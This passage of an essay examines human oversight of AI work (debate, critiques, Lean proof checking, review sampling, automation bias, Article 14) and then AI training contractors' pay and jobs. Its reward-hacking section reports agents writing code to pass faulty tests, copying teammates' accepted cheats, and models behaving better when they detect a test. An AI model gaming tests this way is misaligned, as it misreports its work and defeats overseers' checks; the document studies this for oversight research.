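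### Critiques, smaller pieces and debates

The simplest helper is a model that lists the faults in another model's answer. The reviewer then only has to decide whether each fault is real, which is usually easier than finding it. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People who saw a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Larger models were better critics, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that their own answers were also harder to critique. Critiques will therefore keep working only if models' ability to find faults keeps up with how subtle their own faults become.

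In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), a critic model from OpenAI caught more planted errors in code than paid reviewers did, but also reported more problems that didn't exist. People who worked with the critic caught about as many errors as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

Another approach is to split the work into parts that a person can check. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, until it had covered a whole book. A person could judge any one step by reading a few pages. But small errors add up. If a job has 100 parts and a reviewer judges each one correctly 99% of the time, the chance of judging them all correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

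Some faults are also visible only when someone compares the parts. The schedule to the Caravel contract has a ten-day notice period, but Greenleaf's playbook has a two-day limit. Each looks normal in its own document, so a person who checks the two separately will find nothing wrong.

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Suppose a calculation has 1,024 steps, and one model says the result is right while the other says it is wrong. The first model states the intermediate result at the halfway point, and its opponent says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this on that half. After ten rounds, one step is left, and the judge can settle the debate by checking it.

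*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that, in theory, a judge could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This requires that the number of rounds can grow moderately with the size of the question. Without a debate, the judge could only check problems whose full solution is short enough to read. The paper argues that research on oversight should centre on learning. A developer has to work with whatever debaters its training produces, and these may not argue as well as the theory requires for people to supervise models that solve PSPACE problems.

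Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people play the debaters and found that a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and tangled that the honest one knew it was wrong but couldn't say where. The halving procedure then fails because the honest debater doesn't know which half to choose.

### What the debate experiments found

The first debate experiment, in 2018, used a program as the judge. The program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% of the time when two debaters chose them.

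Later experiments used human judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about a story they could not read, and debaters could show them short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help.

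The comparison is a little unfair to consultancy, because the researchers told consultants to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people played the consultant, they caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. A real adviser who was right 95% of the time would compare much better.

A bigger reservation is that a well-chosen quotation could supply the information these judges lacked, but it can't give someone the skill to follow a proof. Kenton and colleagues (2024), using weaker models as judges, also tried tasks where the judge and the debaters had the same information. Debate still beat consultancy, but often did no better than letting the judge answer alone.

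The newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), recorded what judges believed before and after each debate, so it could count how many wrong judges the debate corrected and how many right ones it misled. It found that people corrected their mistakes and weaker models did not. Less confident judges benefited more.

Counting both groups is important because the same debate can help one set of judges and harm another. If w is the share of judges who start out wrong, c the share of these whom the debate corrects, and m the share of the others whom it misleads, accuracy changes by

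w × c − (1 − w) × m

Suppose a debate corrects half of the judges who start out wrong and misleads a tenth of those who start out right. Accuracy rises by 14 percentage points if 40% of judges start out wrong, but falls by 4 points if only 10% do. A firm should therefore hold debates only about the questions its reviewers often get wrong.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* appears to contradict the finding about weaker models. It reports that a weaker model gives a stronger one more accurate rewards in training after watching a debate than after a consultancy or after seeing only the answer. Both results could be true, because a judge that is not good at correcting its first opinion can still do better after a debate than after a misleading consultancy. A developer that plans to replace human judges with cheap models should test the models on questions they initially get wrong.

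None of these methods removes the disadvantage of supervising a stronger system. Engels and colleagues had weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). When the gap in ability was so large that the stronger side would normally win ten games out of eleven, supervision succeeded 52% of the time in debate and at most 14% in the other three games, which included finding a hidden flaw in code. Success rates fell further as the supervised model became stronger.

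### When help misleads the reviewer

How an AI system presents its findings can matter as much as how often it is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims that an AI system was unsure about. When the system's verdict was right, showing people only the evidence it had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, which is no real difference. Other kinds of help made people rely on the system too much. They helped most when the system was right but did the most harm when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve.

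*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compares two kinds of AI assistance for people reporting illegal content online, who had to choose which law the content broke. Some received a recommendation with an explanation. Others used an "evaluative" assistant, which gave the case for and against the options without recommending one. When the AI was wrong, people with the evaluative assistant chose correctly 28 percentage points more often. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, that adds 2.8 points to overall accuracy, but a loss of just over 3 points when the AI is right would cancel the gain. An organisation should therefore measure the effect on accuracy in both cases before adopting such a design.

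Relying on AI can be worthwhile even if it leads to some errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for courts that have to check a claimant's paperwork when the other side doesn't respond. The assistant alone did better than people alone on every requirement. People using it followed some of its wrong advice but caught most of its mistakes, and the gains from its help were larger than the losses. On most requirements, they did better than the assistant alone. This is encouraging, but the reviewers could look up each answer in the file, which isn't possible when the work exceeds their skill.

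Shared help can also make reviewers' judgments less independent. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same AI critique to rate a research paper whose original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. Four people are too few to prove anything, but a manager who saw only the new scores might mistake the effect of one critique for agreement between four experts. A firm can avoid this by having each reviewer write down an opinion before seeing the critique.

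### A proof of 17 million lines

The best example of people supervising work they could not have checked themselves is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, 2026. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". The proof is 17 million lines long, and one person working full-time at ten seconds a line would need about 24 years to read it.

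Nobody had to check the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by hand, because it is written in Lean and a program could check every step. The program follows fixed rules of logic, so its result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct one day after its release.

What people had to confirm was that the computer had checked the right thing. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which turns one complex number into another. A complex number, s, has a real part, written Re(s), and an imaginary part. In words close to Lean's, the statement is that for every s,

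if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

A mathematician has to check each condition. For example, the function ζ has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so its mathematical library, Mathlib, supplies an arbitrary one. Excluding 1 keeps that value from affecting the statement. A wrong condition could have made the proof worthless. If someone had accidentally restricted the statement to numbers whose real part is greater than 1, it would have been easy to prove, because mathematicians have long known that ζ is never zero there.

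The definition of ζ needs the same care, since a correct proof about the wrong function would be useless. Mathlib already contained both the definition and the statement, and experts had vetted them. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes both. The statement existed well before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

Every proof also rests on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. A dishonest or careless author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) confirms that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. All 175,187 files of the proof compiled without errors, and one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

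Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but the checking programs determine whether the proof passes. Someone who distrusted Claude could have repeated every step without it, and dozens of people ran the proof on their own computers and got the same result. According to the Lean community blog, two separate tools also compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

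### Why most work has no such checker

A formal proof is unusual because a short statement specifies exactly what a very long proof must establish, so people can read the statement and leave the rest to the computer. Even in mathematics, this only works for proofs written in formal language. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it released a batch of mathematical results in October 2026, because a sign error had undermined an argument, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The proof checker Lean would have rejected that step if the argument had been formalised.

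No comparable statement exists for the Caravel memo. A program could check the rule "notice must arrive within two days", but Greenleaf also wants to know whether ten days is dangerous with this supplier, whether to use its bargaining power on the point, and how a court would interpret an ambiguous clause. Specifying exactly what counts as a correct answer to all these questions would take more work than reviewing the memo. It would also turn every disagreement about the memo into a disagreement about the statement.

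Software lies in between. People can state precisely that a program must never send data to the wrong customer, and a computer can sometimes prove that it doesn't. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report in which agents updated old scientific programs, shifting much of the work from writing code to verifying results. A computer can compare the new program's output with the old one's. But if both programs use the same wrong formula, their outputs will match, and only someone who knows the science will notice the error.

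As models get better at translating between ordinary and formal language, checkers like Lean may be able to verify more of their work. People would then spend their time checking whether the formal statement means what they intended, which is much less to read than the work itself. But if the same model translates the request and does the work, it could make the same mistake in both, so someone else should check the translation.

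### How many clean reviews are enough

When there is no automatic checker, people can review a random sample. If a model fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance of finding no failures in n randomly chosen cases falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if reviewers find no failures in n cases, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 300 cases and no failures, that limit is about 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 cases without a failure. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours of review, which would cost $500,000 for lawyers at $200 an hour.

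If reviewers find a single failure, they need about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim, instead of 30,000 clean ones. If they catch only 80% of failures, they need 37,500 clean reviews. A law firm that produces 20,000 memos a month would have to review every memo for about two months. By then it may be using a newer model, and would have to start again or explain why the old results still apply.

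The calculation also assumes that the reviewed cases resemble the others. More reviews won't help if they cover only tests and the model behaves better when it detects a test. Choosing which cases to review after the model has finished real work is safer, because the model can't detect in advance which ones will be reviewed. It may still behave differently if it has information that its work is reviewed at all.

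Clustered failures are a less obvious problem. Suppose a firm picks 300 clients at random and reviews 100 memos for each. If the model misreads some clients' playbooks, it will get all of those clients' memos wrong and everyone else's right. The 30,000 reviews contain about as much information as 300. If they find no errors, they show only that the model fails for fewer than 1% of clients.

Picking individual memos at random avoids this, but still measures only average performance. Suppose one contract in 50,000 is under Maltese law and the model fails on all of them. A random sample of 30,000 will more likely than not contain no Maltese contracts. The overall failure rate could be as low as 1 in 50,000, but the model would still fail the Maltese client every time. The firm should also deliberately sample unusual and expensive cases, where checks are most valuable.

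### Attention and deference

A reviewer who has to look through 30,000 clean cases will get bored and miss things. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the occasional jump that was twice as long as usual. They missed about 16% of these double-length jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

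A better model may therefore cause its reviewers to miss a larger share of its failures. If the failure rate falls from 50% to 1% and the share the reviewer misses rises from 7% to 30%, the failures that get past the reviewer still fall from 3.5% of all cases to 0.3%. The work is much safer, but the reviewer contributes less to that than before, and a catch rate measured on the old model will overstate the share of failures the reviewer now catches. Airports counter this decline by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff see. A firm can likewise plant errors in the work its reviewers check, which also lets it measure how many they miss.

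Even attentive reviewers are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group assessed about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 46%.

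Skills that people rarely use may also fade. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 experienced doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% after it. Critics replied that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect this rate. The researchers also didn't report how long the examinations took. The evidence from aviation is older and stronger. Pilots who rely on automation keep most of their manual skill, but become worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next, which are the skills a supervisor most needs.

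Governments have often written rules that ignore these problems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded that most people can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. That person may also take the blame when something goes wrong. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that people can oversee it effectively.

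The newer experiments make Green's conclusion look slightly too pessimistic. In the default judgment study, people caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and in the fact-checking study, the right kind of help did no harm when the system was wrong. But the experiments support Green's proposal, because nobody could have known which design would work without testing it on people.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

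Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

| The overseer must be able to | Can people do it? |
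|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly | Partly. Published error rates help, but people miss rare faults |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Yes, but awareness alone does little to prevent it |
| Interpret the system's output correctly | Often, if the system shows its evidence |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | Yes, if their employer gives them enough time and doesn't punish them for it |
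| Interrupt the system | Yes, unless it does the damage within seconds |

The second row is the weakest part of the law, because an overseer can know about automation bias and still have it. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

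The EU has postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Companies can use the time to test their overseers by planting unfair decisions among real ones and counting how many the overseers reverse.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not cover everything that might worry people about advanced AI. The high-risk list does not include tools that review commercial contracts or the coding agents that AI developers use in their own research.

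### How researchers and agents divide the work at OpenAI

Supervision is changing fastest for those agents. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rise may not come entirely from better models, because researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate.

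Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. A researcher who trusted agents equally with both tasks would seriously misjudge their ability at one of them.

AI agents already produce more work than anyone can read in full. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who spent half of each workday checking would have about five minutes for each hour that an agent ran. Running time is only a rough measure of output, since an agent may spend hours waiting for an experiment.

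People still make most of the important choices. According to OpenAI's September report under the same main title, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. This division of work resembles what Catalini and colleagues call a sandwich, in which people set the aim, machines do the work, and people check the result and take responsibility for it.

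People may come to contribute fewer of the research ideas. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop". In the sample that OpenAI examined, they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. People can easily keep the final decision, but if agents propose the ideas, run the experiments and summarise the results, the person who decides will know only what the agents report.

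### Why correcting one case at a time can fail

Supervisors usually assume that rejecting bad work is enough to deal with it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when other agents can see the rejected work. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents running on six leading commercial models.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, so correct code would always fail. Agents could submit the correct code anyway, report the test, or cheat by writing code designed to pass it, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file that listed their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

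Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. When the file showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat went on to cheat. This result is harder to interpret, because 33% of agents in another team experiment cheated in the first round, before they had anything to copy. The audit result is better evidence, because the same cheat stayed in view and only its label changed.

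Vaid suggests two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat acceptance of a cheat as permission, and they often gave it as their reason for copying. The cheat also showed them how to pass a test that every honest attempt had failed, and a rejected cheat shows the method just as well. A reviewer who catches 99% of cheats may therefore still be teaching other agents to cheat if the rejected ones stay where those agents can read them.

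Supervisors have to change what the agents see. Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if they came early. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Admitting that the test was faulty roughly halved copying in two models but only reduced it from 95% to 81% in a third. Removing rejected cheats from the shared file and fixing the test would probably do more than any label, since agents that saw only honest work rarely cheated.

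The experiments are limited because every task was a programming problem whose tests no honest solution could pass, and most real tests are not like that. Within one conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on the next problem, but the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a rival model did. The main lesson for supervisors is to test agents in the teams they will work in, because an agent that behaves well alone may not behave well in a group.

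### Using AI to supervise AI

No group of people can read 46 hours of agent activity per researcher per day, so other models will do most of the direct supervision. They can read everything, including the 30,000 clean cases that would bore a person, without becoming less attentive. They can also compare a thousand sessions to find a pattern that nobody would notice in one. A person can then review the few cases the models flag.

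The main danger is that the supervising model shares the faults of the model it supervises, as Catalini and colleagues warn. The supervised model may also learn to produce whatever its supervisor rates highly, as models in training do with their graders.

Comparing two AI checkers gives a first estimate of how many faults both miss. Suppose they examine the same memos separately. One finds 80 faults and the other finds 60, with 48 found by both. The second checker therefore found 60% of the first one's faults. If it is equally good at finding other faults, its 60 are 60% of the total, so there are about 100 faults. Together the checkers found 92, so they both missed about eight.

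This estimate assumes that the checkers' mistakes are unrelated. If neither checker can see some faults, those faults don't affect any of these numbers, and there could as easily be 50 left as eight. Using more checkers of the same kind doesn't solve this. A developer can only find such faults with a different method, such as having experts review a random sample of the memos that both checkers passed, or waiting to see which memos cause trouble.

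Human review of a small sample can reveal a common fault that all the models share, but it will almost certainly miss a rare one. If people reviewed 300 cases that every AI checker had passed and found no faults, this would show that fewer than 1% of such cases contain a fault that people can see. That limit is useful for contract memos, but it is far too high for an agent that could do irreversible damage, and neither more human reviews nor more models of the same kind can easily lower it enough.

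## Pay, security and the number of jobs

Most people who write training tasks or grade answers are contractors. Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI hire them for one project at a time. They include professionals who have lost their jobs, writers without enough work, full-time workers who want a second income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor places tens of thousands of experts on part-time contracts with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

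Much of what outsiders know about conditions comes from the workers. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of them for a March 2026 feature in The Verge, which Longreads excerpts. Screenwriter Ruth Fowler wrote a first-person account for WIRED in May. These accounts explain how the work can go wrong but can't show how often it does.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America's Alphabet branch and the non-profit TechEquity, gives a rough idea of conditions at the low end. It draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 long interviews. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. People with complaints may be more likely to answer a union's survey, so the figures could overstate hardship across the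 industry.

The union concludes that conditions in the US resemble those in poorer countries, where pay can be much lower. In January 2023, Perrigo reported in TIME that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Their employer, Sama, said they could earn up to $3.74. Later that year, The Washington Post interviewed 36 freelancers in the Philippines who worked for a Scale AI subsidiary. All but two said the company had delayed, reduced or cancelled a payment, while Scale said late payments were very rare. Pay rates may have changed since 2023.

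Workers paid by the task also risk earning less per hour when a task is slow or difficult. Bisma Farooq, a journalist in India, told the Reuters Institute about competing for assignments at Invisible Technologies, where the work included blurring identities in images and flagging incorrect language. Farooq usually earned more from freelance journalism.

### What advertised rates leave out

Advertised pay for specialists can be far higher. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the public job boards of AI training companies. On December 4, 2026, it listed 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The table shows the median rate at the highest- and lowest-paying companies in four fields.

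| Field | Highest company median | Lowest company median | Companies compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Companies hire in different countries, which explains some of the pay gap but not all of it. Among law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, Surge's median was still 12.5 times Volga's, at $300 against $24. The roles may also require different qualifications, since both a surgeon and a medical secretary can do medical work.

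The median pay in job adverts can also be much higher than the median worker's pay. Dzieza describes a Mercor project for Meta in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour. An advert for such a project might count as one role, just as an advert for a single surgeon would.

Unpaid time reduces the real rate further. If R is the advertised rate, P the number of paid hours and U the number of unpaid hours, the worker really earns

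R × P / (P + U)

an hour. In the union's survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. Someone who earns $15 for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay makes $11.76 an hour.

The difference can be large for specialists too. Suppose a lawyer joins four projects in a year at $100 an hour. A full-time year of 2,000 hours at that rate would pay $200,000, but the projects together provide only 20 hours of paid work a week for 30 weeks, so the lawyer earns $60,000. The lawyer also waits five hours a week for tasks and spends 15 hours per project on interviews, tests and unpaid training. Including that time, the total is 810 hours, and the lawyer earns about $74 an hour. An employee on the same pay would owe about $3,900 less in payroll tax, because a US contractor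 also pays the employer's share.

### Why projects stop without warning

Fowler lost seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. The passage that Longreads quotes describes how the chat channel and shared documents would disappear mid-task without explanation. Mercor replied that it tries to give people "as much notice as possible" when projects change.

Dzieza's account suggests that the stops in work come largely from how developers buy data. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry, so a supplier recruits chemists. They produce a batch of data, then wait while the developer tests whether it improves the model. The developer may next ask for harder tasks, want only organic chemists, or decide that it has enough data. The supplier, like the workers, often has little warning.

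Testing a batch before buying more is sensible, so some pauses are unavoidable, but who pays for them depends on the contract. A supplier could pay its chemists a small retainer while they wait, but it has little reason to, because idle contractors cost it nothing. The supplier even benefits from signing up too many people, since they will compete to finish a new batch quickly.

Contractors with no guaranteed work also have little bargaining power when a supplier changes the terms. In November 2025, Mercor ended the $21-an-hour Meta project early and invited the workers to a new one that paid $16 an hour for what the workers said was the same job. The new rate was below California's minimum wage of $16.50, which does not cover contractors. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands grew and pay or time allowances shrank as projects went on.

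### Monitoring and confidentiality

Mercor requires some contractors to install Insightful, a program that records what they do on their computers. Mercor can deduct time the software classifies as unproductive. Data companies say they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop people from using AI, which would defeat the purpose of buying human work.

But strict time limits can undermine both aims. One worker told Dzieza that they turned Insightful off while reading instructions, then worked unpaid after passing the target time. If people record only three and a half hours for a task that takes five, a manager could reasonably set the next target at three and a half. Another worker, whose target had fallen from eight hours to three and a half, turned the software off and asked chatbots to write the task.

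The union's survey suggests that such pressure is common. More than half of the workers with an estimated time per task thought it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A developer that buys human data should therefore ask how long the work really takes and have a few of its own staff try it under the same limits.

Confidentiality terms also weaken the workers' position. Suppliers use code names for projects and usually don't tell contractors who the client is. Contractors who find out may not disclose it, and some contracts let them describe their work only in very vague terms. Developers have a good reason for some secrecy, because a list of tasks would reveal a model's weaknesses to rivals. But contractors who can't describe past work will find it hard to prove their experience or ask for a higher rate, and those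 who can't discuss their work with each other may not know they are underpaid.

### The case that the work is a good deal

Some people earn a lot from AI training work. The playwright Dzieza interviewed was making $10,000 a month. Surge AI has offered start-up chief executives and venture capitalists up to $1,000 an hour, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Two of the four journalists who spoke to the Reuters Institute earned more from training AI than from journalism, and one of them used the steady income to keep freelancing.

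Flexibility is also valuable to people with children, a disability or another job. A Scale AI spokesperson told Nieman Lab in 2025 that remote, flexible work tended to suit journalists, and the union's report acknowledges that workers value both. Mercor told The Verge that projects can pause or end at any time because clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

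People apply for this work voluntarily, and many more apply than get it, so it must be better than their alternatives. This is a good argument against banning the work, but a weaker one against improving its terms. Many of the workers Dzieza met had taken it after losing other income, in some cases to AI. A person whose only other choice is no contract can rationally accept a bad one, and would still be better off with two weeks' notice.

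The main difficulty is that suppliers may respond to the cost of better terms by hiring fewer people. If a supplier had to pay for three hours of waiting for every 29 hours of work, its labour costs would rise by about 10%. At Mercor, where contractors receive about two-thirds of what clients pay, that would add about 7% to the price. A developer that urgently needs specialists would probably pay the increase. One that buys simple tags might send the work to a cheaper country or use a model instead, so the workers with the worst conditions also have the most to lose from a badly designed rule.

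### Contractors or employees?

Workers have argued in several lawsuits that they should be classed as employees because the companies control them too closely for them to be independent businesses. Dzieza reported in March that workers had filed three class actions against Mercor in six months. Surge AI and Scale AI had faced similar cases, and Scale was settling. One suit alleges that a contractor accepted a voice-recording project without knowing that the scripts were sexually explicit, and risked losing access to the platform if they refused.

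Most of the cases are in California, where a worker is generally an employee unless the company can prove three things: that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the person independently runs a business of that kind. Monitoring software is evidence of control. The second condition may be even harder to prove for a company whose main product is training data, although Mercor could argue that its business is matching experts with clients. California makes exceptions for some licensed professions, so a court could classify a lawyer and an illustrator on the same project differently.

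Employees have a right to the minimum wage, overtime and unemployment insurance. US law also protects them if they discuss their pay or form a union. Independent contractors have no such protection and may break competition law if they agree on prices. A ruling on whether workers are employees could therefore affect these rights as well as the wages in dispute.

Data workers have organised anyway. In Nairobi in May 2023, more than 150 people who moderated content or labelled data for large technology companies voted to form a union. In the US, the union branch behind the survey of data workers has supported people who rate answers for Google through the contractor GlobalLogic. Two of these raters complained to the federal labour board in 2025 that they had lost their jobs for speaking up about pay and conditions. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the raters and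 were responsible for their conditions.

That reply shows another obstacle, which is that the developer decides how much data to buy and can stop at any moment, but the workers can usually bargain only with the supplier. The work is also easy to move. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, contrasted the workers with Uber drivers, who have to be in the city they serve and can organise there. If people in one state win higher pay for tagging videos, a supplier can look for others elsewhere. Specialists in US contract law are harder to replace from abroad.

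### How many jobs there are

AI training is one of the few clear cases of AI creating new work, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CBS News that training agents would become "the largest job category in the world".

Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. That is about $133 each per day, or $1.5 billion a year for all of them. At Mercor's average rate of $85 an hour in October 2025, $4 million pays for about 47,000 hours a day, so the average contractor works about 11 hours a week and the whole group does the work of about 8,600 full-time employees.

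The US labour force has roughly 170 million people. Not all of Mercor's contractors live in the US, but if they did, they would make up about one in 5,700 of that labour force. Converted to full-time jobs, their work would amount to about one job for every 20,000 people. Even if the whole industry were ten times Mercor's size, it would provide 86,000 full-time jobs worldwide.

To see how much growth would be needed, suppose AI eliminated 3.5 million jobs, or 5% of the roughly 70 million management and professional jobs in the US.

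| Share of lost jobs replaced | Full-time jobs needed | Multiple of Mercor's current size | Yearly cost to clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35,000 | 4 | $9 billion |
| 10% | 350,000 | 41 | $88 billion |
| 100% | 3.5 million | 407 | $875 billion |

The costs assume that clients pay about $125 an hour, as they did in late 2025. If the number of jobs doubled every year, a company of Mercor's size would take a little over five years to replace a tenth of the lost jobs, and almost nine to replace all of them. An industry ten times as large would reach each level about three years sooner. The growth would have to come from work that models couldn't yet do, and developers would have to expect each hour of it to be worth more than $125 to them.

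Spending can grow much faster than the number of jobs. Mercor was paying out more than $1.5 million a day in November 2025, according to Slashdot, so its payments rose by more than two and a half times in about eight months. But reports in February and in the summer of 2026 both said it had about 30,000 contractors. Both contractor counts are rounded and one may be out of date. If they are right, most of the extra money went on longer hours or higher rates.

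Higher rates also mean fewer jobs for the same money. At the $15 median in the union's survey, Mercor's $4 million a day would pay for nearly 49,000 full-time jobs instead of 8,600. A developer that replaces general labellers with specialists can therefore spend more on human data while supporting fewer people.

The suppliers' own numbers can overstate the size of the workforce. Scale AI has claimed more than 700,000 graduates on its platform, but a person can register with several companies and get work from none. Dzieza interviewed someone who had applied for dozens of Mercor jobs and been hired for three.

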